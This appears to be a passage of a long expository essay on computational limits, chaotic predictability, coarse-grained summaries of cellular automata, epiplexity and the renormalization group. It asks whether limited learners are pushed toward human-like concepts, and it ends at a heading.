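In a system of 400 components, each on or off, following one history takes about 400 updates per time step, which any computer can do. Listing all the states the system could be in takes 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, steps.

Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. He multiplies the energy of all the matter close enough to have affected us by the age of the universe, then divides by Planck's reduced constant, ħ, which relates energy to the fastest possible rate of change. The estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, but this hardly matters, because ten more components would make the list about 1,000 times longer.

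The number of possible plans grows in the same way. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10³⁰ plans of 30 steps, and checking 10¹⁸ of them a second would take about 30,000 years. If the learner already knows two good intermediate goals that divide the plan into three stretches of ten steps, it has only 3 × 10¹⁰ sequences to check. So a planner without subgoals, like the one Griffiths describes, can't rely on brute force unless its plans are short.

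But a learner can often find the best option without checking every one. Suppose that the 400 components are in a row, and that an arrangement's score is the sum of separate scores for each neighbouring pair. The learner can work along the row, remembering only two partial arrangements at each point: the best one that ends in "on" and the best one that ends in "off". Finding the best of all 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements then takes about 1,600 additions. The answer is exact even though the method discards nearly everything, because what it keeps is a sufficient statistic for the rest of the search. The combinatorial explosion makes it impossible to check every case, but whether a learner must also accept approximate answers depends on the problem.

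### Why quantum histories cost more

A classical system is in one state at a time, but the state of a quantum system includes a number, called an amplitude, for every combination of its parts' states. A classical computer that simulates a single history of 50 quantum bits, or qubits, must in general track 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵.

*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for 50 qubits on the JUPITER supercomputer. At the usual precision, the simulation needed eight times the 2,048 tebibytes of memory available, so the researchers had to use a special technique to make it fit. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. Other methods are faster for particular problems, but they don't work for every quantum computation.

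Following one quantum history can take a classical machine as much computation as listing every state of a classical system. A quantum computer could avoid this by using 50 of its own qubits to represent a 50-qubit system.

### What the laws of physics allow

Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 10⁴⁰ operations in the apple simulation erased one bit, they would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ joules, roughly a twentieth of the energy that humanity uses in a year. Erasing a bit for each state of the 400 components would take about 10¹⁰⁰ joules. Lloyd's figures imply that all the matter in the universe contains only about 10⁶⁸ joules.

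However, Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. According to Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that reversible operations, which lose none, can carry out any computation. In principle, a simulation could therefore release much less heat. The limit also gives a learner no reason to prefer coarse descriptions, since forming them discards information, which must release a minimum amount of heat.

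Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. He based the limit on the uncertainty principle for energy and time, but *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports that other physicists have largely disputed his use of the principle.

Lloyd gets a similar figure from a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. It states that a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state fully distinguishable from the one before. If every operation requires such a change, a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's number. To reach this speed, the computer would have to convert all its mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.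 Ordinary electronics are far below this limit, partly because each logic gate moves millions of electrons, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out.

Even this limit needs further assumptions. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum computer that passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it performs. Its energy does not limit its speed. Jordan concludes that deriving a limit on speed also requires an assumption about how densely a computer can pack information or how fast information can travel.

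Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the computer would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, the minimum for simulating the apple in real time. The table compares this computer with LineShine and with the theoretical limit, assuming every operation contributes fully to the task.

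| Computer | Operations per second | Time to simulate the apple for one second | On-off components whose states it could list in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ years | 85 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 1 second | 157 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.02 nanoseconds | 193 |

Speed increases by a factor of more than 10³² from top to bottom. That makes an infeasible simulation almost instantaneous, but lets the exhaustive search handle only 108 more components.

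The ordinary-matter computer would also need 64 kilograms of matter to store 10²⁵ numbers at 64 bits each. Lloyd warns that getting data in and out would be slow. At 10¹² bits a second, entering the apple's starting state would take about 20 million years, so the computer would need a vast number of inputs working in parallel. Someone would also have to measure all those atoms first. Still, no known law of physics forbids descriptions far finer than the ones people use.

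### Errors that outgrow better measurements

Faster computers can't make up for missing measurements, and in a chaotic system even tiny gaps in the measurements soon matter. If the starting error is δ₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt). A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some level Δ, so it lasts for

forecast horizon = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose a forecast's errors double every 1.5 days and start at 1% of the level that would make the forecast useless. They reach that level after about 6.6 doublings, or ten days. Making the initial measurements ten times as precise adds five days, and making them a million times as precise adds only 30.

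These numbers are close to estimates for real weather. Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the current limit of skilful forecasts at about ten days in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, and found that cutting the uncertainty in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend that by up to five days. In one test, they ran ten forecasts whose starting points differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty. By day 15, the forecasts differed almost as much as randomly chosen weather for that time of year.

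The formula may even overestimate how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, because errors at small scales grow faster. In a standard picture of turbulence, an error takes about 63% as long to spread through eddies (swirls of air) half the size, so each further halving in the size of the eddies we measure adds less time. If knowing only the largest eddies gives one hour of warning, measuring smaller and smaller ones as well gives 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ... hours, which never exceeds about 2.7.

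In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) tested whether random molecular motion is enough to start this process. They used a simplified model of turbulence with values typical of the air near the ground. Their formula implies that molecular noise makes eddies 10 centimetres across unpredictable in about two seconds, and eddies a kilometre across in about 17 minutes. Reducing the noise made almost no difference to these times. The probabilities of different flows remained predictable even though individual flows did not. Nobody has confirmed these results for the full equations of fluid motion, which require too much computation to simulate under these conditions.

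There is some evidence that large-scale weather is predictable for longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took a record of past weather and adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast, a machine-learning forecasting model, reproduced what happened next. This reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

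But they needed to know the later weather to make the adjustments, so a forecaster couldn't have done the same at the time. The same adjustments helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its error by at most 21%, on day four. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) achieved a similar improvement by adjusting GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions. Part of the original gain therefore probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors, and it is still unclear how much further ahead forecasts could reach with better measurements.

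### Why this doesn't make human concepts unavoidable

No learner can do exhaustive search or long-range forecasting of chaotic systems in complete detail, so every learner has to leave out some detail and rely on summaries. Those summaries need not be concepts like "apple" and "bird".

A forager who can remember only one bit about each plant could divide eight species into two groups of four in 35 ways. The memory limit gives no reason to choose the division that separates edible plants from poisonous ones.

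The limits also don't require summaries as coarse as ours. You could divide an apple into 200 million cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide and record ten properties of each, such as temperature and sugar content. This description would leave out nearly everything about the atoms, but it would be far more detailed than "a ripe apple with a bruise". Updating its two billion numbers 100 times a second, with 100 operations per update, would take 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. At its benchmark speed, LineShine could do this for about 100,000 apples at once.

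The conclusion about human concepts requires another premise. One candidate is that, for tasks any capable learner would face, human concepts are already nearly as useful as any that a learner could form with the same amount of computation. People who expect the need to save computation to lead different minds to the same concepts would argue for this premise. The limits on computation don't establish it, because they depend on energy, memory and the number of possibilities, not on what a learner is trying to do.

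Chaos provides part of such a premise, because it limits what anyone can predict. Someone forecasting the weather a year ahead will probably have to settle for averages and probabilities, however powerful their computer. But a learner with enough data and computation could work out separate probabilities for every hour and square kilometre, and might never need a category such as "a mild spring".

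## When does step-by-step simulation beat a learned summary?

Simulating every step is wasteful when a formula gives the answer directly. Suppose each cell in a long row contains 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After a million steps, each cell contains the value that the cell a million places to its left started with, because an even number of reversals cancels out.

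This is rule 15 of the elementary cellular automata, a family of systems in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 30 is barely more complicated than rule 15, but it produces patterns that look random. Each cell copies its left neighbour's value, but reverses it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.

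The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running every step. He suspected that most complex-looking rules are irreducible, and that irreducible processes in nature are why scientists struggle to understand complex systems. Proving irreducibility is difficult. The best-known proof concerns rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can, so a general shortcut for rule 110 would be a shortcut for all computations.

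### Exact summaries of irreducible systems

An irreducible system can still have a predictable summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for summaries of all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and searched for a simple rule that the coarse cells obey. They accepted a coarse rule only if two procedures gave the same answer for every possible starting row:

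- run the original rule for N steps, then summarise the result
- summarise the starting row, then run the coarse rule for one step

Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus the variants you get by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspected they had run out of computing power, since they could check every way of reducing a block to 0 or 1 only for blocks of up to four cells. Later researchers developed other search methods, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), so 240 is a minimum.

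The summaries differ greatly in how much they leave out. Rule 146 produces random-looking patterns, but grouping its cells into blocks of three gives a very simple coarse version, in which a coarse cell is 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. This works because three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row in the previous step. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink by one cell at each end per step, and the coarse rule predicts exactly when large stretches disappear.

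The summary predicts nothing else. If the starting row is random, one block in eight is solid, and a coarse cell carries 0.54 bits of the three in its block. Three steps later, only one block in 512 is still solid, and a coarse cell carries about 0.02 bits. The summary soon becomes a row of zeros, while the original rule keeps producing complicated patterns.

Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a more useful summary. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld replace each pair of cells with the number of cars in it. The three possible values roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams. An exact rule describes how these regions move, so you can predict where the jams will be, but not the positions of individual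 cars.

For rule 110, the only simple summary they found is trivial. The rule can never produce the pattern 01010, so a coarse cell that records whether its block contains this pattern is always 0 after the first step. They also found summaries that keep everything relevant to the long-term behaviour, but these are only slightly shorter than the full description. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block states, which shortens the description of a block from 12 bits to about 11.5.

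Another automaton, with 14 possible values per cell, is a better example of a system whose details can only be found by step-by-step simulation but whose coarse behavior is predictable. It can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its designers left parts of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their current values. The completed rule has a coarse version with four values in which nothing ever changes. This version records three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

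Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost all cellular automata can be summarized by a coarser version at a large enough scale. A complete table of what happens to blocks of four cells over four steps has 4,096 entries of four bits each, but the eight bits that define the original rule are enough to generate it. They conjecture that this redundancy makes summaries easier to find, and their numerical experiments support the idea. However, part of their evidence counts a summary that is always 0 as a success, so a predictable summary may not answer a question anyone cares about.

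Many rules have several valid summaries. The system limits which summaries are valid, and the observer chooses among them, so learners with different interests could use different exact summaries of the same system.

### How much does a limited learner have to know?

Most learners can settle for approximate predictions, so they have more summaries to choose from. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much a learner has to know to make good predictions with limited computation. They start from a two-part code, which describes a model and then whatever the model leaves unexplained, and add a time limit T. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data X within that limit, they choose the one that minimises

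length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure an observer can extract within the time limit. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

Data can have low epiplexity because they are too simple or because they are too hard. A repeating string is simple enough for a short program to describe. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator also comes from a short program, but an observer who doesn't know the generator's starting value can't find any pattern in the time available. The best the observer can do is treat every string as equally likely, which takes a very short program, so this output has low epiplexity too.

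Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of many sizes and estimate how many bits of information each one learns. Their simpler method measures how many more bits the network needs to encode each training example when it first sees it than after training, then adds up the differences. If 1,000 examples each take three more bits at first, the estimate is 3,000 bits. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network through similar training. It usually gives a figure several times lower, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

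In one experiment, researchers trained networks to look at a row of 64 cells in a cellular automaton and predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 had little epiplexity or entropy, since the answer is the original row shifted by 48 places. Rule 30 had almost no epiplexity and the maximum entropy, because the networks learned nothing that improved their predictions. Rule 54, which produces moving structures that collide, had high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

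### The point at which simulation takes over

Finzi and colleagues then compared learning shortcuts for rule 54 with simulating it. All the networks had to predict the row after 64 steps. Some predicted it directly, while others, called looped networks, first wrote out intermediate rows. These rows counted towards both the computing time and the length of the description, so simulation had no unfair advantage.

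With small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, the direct networks predicted better and their epiplexity rose. Finzi and colleagues think they were learning to recognise more kinds of moving structure and how these collide. Beyond a certain budget, a looped network suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. This was probably because the network had learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly.

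The winning network didn't write out every step. It predicted 16 rows, each four steps after the last. Networks with fewer intermediate rows had no advantage over direct prediction. One reason may be how quickly the problem grows with the length of each jump, because a cell's value after k steps can depend on 2k + 1 cells:

| Rows predicted | Steps per jump | Cells that can affect each value | Possible patterns of those cells | Better than direct prediction? |
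|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 9 | 512 | yes, with enough computation |
| 8 | 8 | 17 | 131,072 | no |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | 8.6 billion | no |
| 2 | 32 | all 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | no |
| 1 (direct) | 64 | all 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | – |

With jumps of eight steps or more, the network still has to learn a hard prediction task, and it also has to process the extra rows.

This is the clearest case so far of a learner that needs fewer concepts once it has more computation. The moving structures still exist, but the learner can predict the cells without tracking them. The evidence for what the networks learned is indirect, because epiplexity counts bits without showing whether they describe collisions or something no person would recognise.

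Even with enough computation, a network may not learn to simulate. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports that one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, correctly completed only 39.1% of its runs of the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, even though the rule was familiar. In another test, giving the network direct access to each cell's previous neighbourhood raised its success rate from 25.8% to 99.9%. When simulation beats a learned summary therefore depends on the learner's design as well as its computing budget.

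### Simulating without the full starting state

Step-by-step simulation also requires knowing the starting state. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 30 by hiding up to five cells of a 32-cell row and training networks to predict the row four steps later. The networks learned the task when no cells were hidden. Hiding h cells left 2ʰ possible starting rows, and the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with h.

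The networks output the new row one cell at a time, so they could use the first few cells to work out what the hidden ones must have been. Their behaviour was consistent with trying every possibility and eliminating those that didn't fit. With five hidden cells there are 32 possibilities, but with 40 there would be about a trillion. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, because the networks had to learn to infer the missing values as well as apply the rule.

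Inference does not always take so much computation. In a second test, each sequence of symbols came from a table that gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. Finzi and colleagues gave the networks part of the table. The networks learned to use the probabilities they were given and to estimate the others from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the sequences did no estimating. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was, because the networks then needed both methods.

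Even a learner that knows the exact laws of a system may need concepts that don't appear in those laws, because it has to reason backwards from incomplete observations. A doctor with a perfect simulation of the human body would still have to work out which disease a patient had before running it.

### Does more computation usually reveal more structure?

Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden drop with rule 54 as unusual. They expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data, at least for budgets that aren't extraordinarily high. They accept that a short program might in principle reproduce such data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but they think no physically possible observer could run it.

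Their formulas suggest that structure accumulates slowly. While computation is scarce, a thousandfold increase would raise the epiplexity of text by a factor of about 3.7. With unlimited computation, the epiplexity of a trillion tokens would level off at about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes), or roughly 3% of the total description, and the rest would still look random.

These figures extrapolate from the smooth improvement of existing language models. They can't show whether a much more powerful learner would find a shorter explanation, because the formulas don't allow for a sudden change of method. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their general argument for rising epiplexity may miss such changes. In *Financial Epiplexity*, which presents a theory of how much investors can learn from markets, Noguer i Alonso (2026) proves that epiplexity need not keep rising with computation.

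An unlimited learner might also manage with less structure in mathematics. In the blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, Suhas Kotha points out that a short program could find every theorem by generating all possible strings and checking which ones are valid proofs. A learner with limited time would do better with a longer program that included the most reusable ideas. On this view, many mathematical concepts are useful because they save time, so an unlimited learner wouldn't need them.

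Learning more structure from data doesn't necessarily help with a given task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict but raised its epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. After further training, the board-first networks were better at judging who was winning, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

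Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) prove the same point in *Compositional Objectives*. They construct two representations with identical scores on an approximation of epiplexity that researchers can use as a training goal. One representation allows perfect classification, while the other allows classification no better than chance.

Other follow-ups examine what learning the structure requires. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a measure of the structure a learner could extract in principle, and studies the resources a learner must use to extract it in a finite time. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits of structure a system learns per joule of energy. A short simulation program might score lower on such a measure if it used a lot of energy every time it ran.

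### Weather forecasts combine both methods

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses physical equations to update them every few minutes of simulated time. It can't represent things smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud on a coarse grid, so it uses formulas for their average effect. A finer grid replaces some of these formulas with direct simulation. But halving the width of the cells quadruples the number of columns of air and roughly halves the longest usable time step, so it takes about eight times as much computation. Going from 9-kilometre cells to 1-kilometre cells would take about 730 times as much. The model could then simulate large storm clouds directly, but it would still need a formula for droplets.

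Learned forecasters such as GraphCast skip most of the steps, typically jumping six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 predictions. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model, AIFS, alongside its conventional one. AIFS used a grid of about 28 kilometres, compared with 9 for the conventional model. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

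In this case the learned summary beats the simulation at some tasks, even though forecasters have enough computing power to run both. Unlike the simulation of rule 54, a weather simulation is never exact, so it makes errors that a learned model can avoid. But the learned models depend on simulation, because they train mainly on reconstructions of past weather, which scientists make by combining observations with a conventional model.

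Climate is a different problem because chaos makes the weather on a particular day decades ahead unpredictable, but a climate model only has to get the statistics right. Finzi and colleagues show this with the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system from research on moving air. A language model trained on the system's states learned how often each region of states occurs in the long run, even though the exact path can't be predicted for long with limited precision.

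A learner can get such statistics from past data only if the system stays the same. The climate is changing, and past weather records contain few examples of conditions in a much warmer world. Simulation has an advantage there because the basic equations of motion and heat would still apply, though the formulas for clouds might not.

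## Does coarse-graining in physics explain what deep networks do?

Physicists use a method called the renormalization group to find out which small-scale details affect a system's large-scale statistics. They repeatedly replace the system with a coarser version of itself and track how the rules describing it change. Deep networks also turn detailed inputs, such as pixels, into broader descriptions one layer at a time, and some researchers think the two processes are closely related.

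### Removing every second magnet

The one-dimensional Ising model is a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to line up. Two neighbours are e^(2K) times as likely to agree as to disagree, or 7.4 times when K = 1.

We now remove every second magnet. To find the coupling between those that remain, we take three in a row, A, B and C, and remove B. Each neighbouring pair contributes a factor of e^K if the two magnets point the same way and e^(−K) if they point in opposite directions.

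- If A and C agree, B can match both of them or neither, and the two cases add up to e^(2K) + e^(−2K).
- If A and C disagree, B always matches exactly one of them, and the two cases add up to 2.

So A and C agree (e^(2K) + e^(−2K))/2 times as often as they disagree, which is 3.76 times when K = 1. A direct link between them with coupling K′ would make this ratio e^(2K′). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

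tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If K is 1, K′ is about 0.66. The remaining magnets form another chain of the same kind, so you can repeat the step:

| Original distance between remaining neighbours | Coupling | Chance that they agree | Bits that one gives about the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.009 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 50.6% | 0.0001 |

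The shorter chain gives exactly the right probabilities for the magnets that remain, but you can no longer tell for certain which way the others pointed. If a chain starts at K = 2, K falls to 0.96 after three steps, and from then on the chain behaves almost like the one that started at K = 1. The original coupling only affects how far apart two magnets must be before they are practically independent.

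### Why large scales forget small details

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows as they coarse-grain the system, and irrelevant if it shrinks. The coupling in the chain is irrelevant. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give an example with simplified images. The probability of an image depends on a series of terms, with strengths y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on. The y₀ term involves brightness, y₁ involves differences in brightness between neighbouring points, and later terms involve finer variations. Averaging the image over blocks b pixels wide changes the strengths to

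yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) yᵢ

With blocks two pixels wide, each round quadruples y₀, leaves y₁ unchanged and cuts y₂ to a quarter. After five rounds, y₂ is about a thousandth of its original value, and the later terms are smaller still.

Because most microscopic details affect only irrelevant quantities, systems made of very different parts can behave alike at large scales. For example, the Ising model describes a two-dimensional sheet of magnets that mostly point the same way below a critical temperature. Near that temperature, the model also describes density fluctuations in a fluid about to boil under the right pressure, and fluctuations in mixtures of liquids about to separate.

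Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured how well microscopic parameters can be inferred from large-scale data. In one of their models, a particle stays in place or hops up to three sites left or right, with a separate probability for each of the seven moves. After one step, all seven probabilities can be inferred equally well from the particles' positions. After many steps, only three combinations of them are still fairly easy to measure, which are the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift and how fast they spread out.

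For example, suppose one particle chooses equally among all seven moves, while another chooses equally among five and never moves exactly two sites. Their average squared hop is 4 in both cases. Ten hops of the first particle have a 97% chance of including a two-site hop, which would show that it isn't the second kind. But after 100 steps, both kinds have nearly the same bell-shaped distribution of positions, and you would need to observe the final positions of millions of particles to tell which kind they were.

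Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sheet of magnets with 13 adjustable settings. When they observed fewer and more widely spaced magnets at the critical temperature, only two combinations of settings stayed easy to measure. These were the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of an outside magnetic field. Models of radioactive decay and cell signalling also depend mainly on a few combinations, although we can't always coarse-grain such models step by step.

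### A match between magnets and networks

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, connected this procedure with restricted Boltzmann machines. These networks have visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. An energy function E(v, h) determines the probability of each combination of visible states v and hidden states h. Training adjusts the network until its visible units reproduce the statistics of the data. Researchers can stack these networks by using the hidden units of one as the data for the next.

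The physicist Leo Kadanoff had developed a version of renormalization that links the original magnets to a smaller number of coarse ones through an adjustable function T(v, h). Mehta and Schwab match the two methods by setting

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

where H is the energy function of the original magnets. The coarse magnets then have exactly the same energy function as the network's hidden units.

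This equation supplies a T for every Boltzmann machine, including an untrained one, so it can't show that training finds useful summaries. Mehta and Schwab's experiment is more important. They trained a stack of these machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on simulated sheets of magnets slightly above the critical temperature. The units came to depend on compact blocks of magnets, and the blocks were larger in higher layers. This resembles the way physicists group magnets, although the network's design didn't specify which magnets were neighbours. The 25 units at the top were enough to reconstruct the main features of a sheet.

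However, Mehta and Schwab chose the layer sizes and penalised the network for using many connections. Nearby magnets are also the most strongly correlated, so many compression methods would group them.

Lin and colleagues object that renormalization makes sense only after someone has specified which features matter. If you want to know whether a liquid will burn your finger, you need to know little more than its temperature. Without a question like this, you have no reason to prefer temperature to any other summary. Mehta and Schwab's networks learned from data alone, without a question to specify which features mattered.

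Lin and Tegmark also constructed a coarse-graining that preserves a system's free energy but not the probabilities of its original states. Free energy is a single number calculated from all the states together, so very different systems can share it. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agree that preserving free energy isn't enough. They point out that their mapping relies on a stronger condition, which the counterexample violates:

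Σ e^(T(v, h)) = 1, summed over h, for every v

When this condition holds, e^T is the probability of each coarse state given the original one. That answers the counterexample, but Schwab and Mehta chose not to discuss the other criticisms. The condition also doesn't determine which features matter. Setting every coarse magnet by a coin toss would satisfy it but preserve no information about the original magnets.

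### Letting distant magnets decide

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, propose a criterion that rules out coin tosses. Their algorithm chooses the summary of a small block of magnets that gives the most information about the system beyond a buffer zone. The buffer stops the algorithm from favouring short-range patterns.

For a two-by-two block in a sheet of magnets, the algorithm learned to weight all four magnets equally, which amounts to the majority vote physicists use. Repeating the process located the critical temperature to within 1%. In a one-dimensional chain, however, Koch-Janusz and Ringel calculate that a single magnet at one end is the best of three plausible summaries of a long block. It provides about twice as much information about the surroundings as a vote between the two end magnets, while a vote among all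 the magnets is almost useless.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel also tested the algorithm on grids covered with dominoes. Theorists had used difficult mathematics to show that the large-scale behaviour of these grids depends on quantities resembling electric fields. The algorithm found these quantities from samples alone. It also ignored pairs of magnets added as a distraction, even though each pair formed a conspicuous pattern. Ordinary Boltzmann machines, which are trained to reproduce any pattern in the data, however local, learned different features. The researchers conclude that such networks do not generally perform renormalization.

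The new criterion is a form of the information bottleneck, with the block as the input and the distant surroundings as the thing to predict. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved that when compression is strong, the feature that the bottleneck keeps is the most relevant one in the physicists' sense. They consider magnets on a long cylinder of circumference L, with a buffer of length B. When L is large, the bottleneck keeps nothing until β reaches about

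e^(4πΔB/L)

where Δ is smaller for more relevant features. At the critical temperature of a two-dimensional sheet, the most relevant feature is the overall magnetisation, with Δ = 1/8. If the buffer is as long as the circumference, magnetisation becomes worth remembering when β is about 4.8. If it is twice as long, β must reach about 23. Over one circumference, the correlation due to magnetisation falls to 46% of its original strength, while the correlation due to the next most relevant feature, with Δ = 1, falls to 0.2%. Gordon and colleagues also solved the bottleneck equations numerically for a small cylinder, and found that magnetisation appeared at the value of β they had predicted.

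This result explains why someone interested in distant magnets should track magnetisation, but it takes that interest as given. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that most forms of renormalization need an order in which to remove details, while the bottleneck needs a variable to predict. Someone has to choose that order or variable. For example, satellite maps of radiation from the early universe also contain radio signals from our own galaxy. Cosmologists treat those signals as noise, but an astronomer studying the galaxy would want to keep them.

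### What do trained layers discard?

In an image classifier, the labels determine which details matter, even very small ones. A crack in an aircraft wing may cover only a few pixels of a photograph. Averaging the image over large blocks would erase the crack, but a network trained to find cracks has to keep it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the real puzzle is how networks find functions that recognise dog-sized objects from pixel-scale inputs.

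Lin and colleagues give a broader explanation of why layers help. Much real data comes from a series of simple steps, which a network can reverse one at a time. In their cosmology example, about ten numbers describing the universe determine a pattern of radiation, which leads to about 10¹² satellite measurements. Analysts work back through the stages, trying at each one to keep all information about the original ten numbers. The stages don't have to run from small scales to large ones. Layers can also greatly reduce computation without discarding any detail that matters. A deep network can multiply 32 numbers with about 160 artificial neurons, while a network with one hidden layer needs about 4.3 billion.

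Direct comparisons between networks and renormalization have given mixed results. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) compares one layer of a Boltzmann machine trained on magnets with one step of renormalization, and finds both similar patterns of correlation and important differences. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) describes a network trained on the one-dimensional chain. As training converged, the coupling between the outputs of its feature layers approached zero, as it does under repeated renormalization. But zero coupling only means that the outputs are independent, which could happen for other reasons. The evidence would be more convincing if successive layers reproduced the intermediate couplings from renormalization, such as 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11.

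Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tested whether learned representations discard microscopic settings, as large-scale descriptions in physics do. They fed the activity of a fixed random network of 500 units into a small layer trained to help predict chaotic systems, and repeated this with 100 different settings of the fixed network. Before training, a score based on the small layer contained 22% as much information about these settings as the fixed network's own activity did. Training reduced this to 4%. Training with scrambled prediction targets still reduced it to about 15%, so some of the reduction didn't depend on learning the task.

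The score measures how much the small layer reveals about the true state of the chaotic system. It can therefore show that different networks' representations are equally informative, but not that they are the same. Rajpal and Goodman also measured how well the layer predicted its own future compared with individual units. This measure first fell, then recovered about 32 rounds of training after the forgetting, but only when the targets were genuine. Summarising a system's changing state and becoming insensitive to its fixed settings may therefore be separate processes.

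Recent work mostly uses renormalization as a source of tools. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) applies it to scaling laws, which describe how networks improve as they get more resources. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (2025) studies networks that learn renormalization transformations, and finds a tension between building in symmetries and keeping the networks flexible. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes ways to measure which features of a network matter at which scale. It claims only that the theory suggests useful questions and ways in which interpretability methods might fail, not that networks are strictly renormalizable.

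### When would a better learner need the details?

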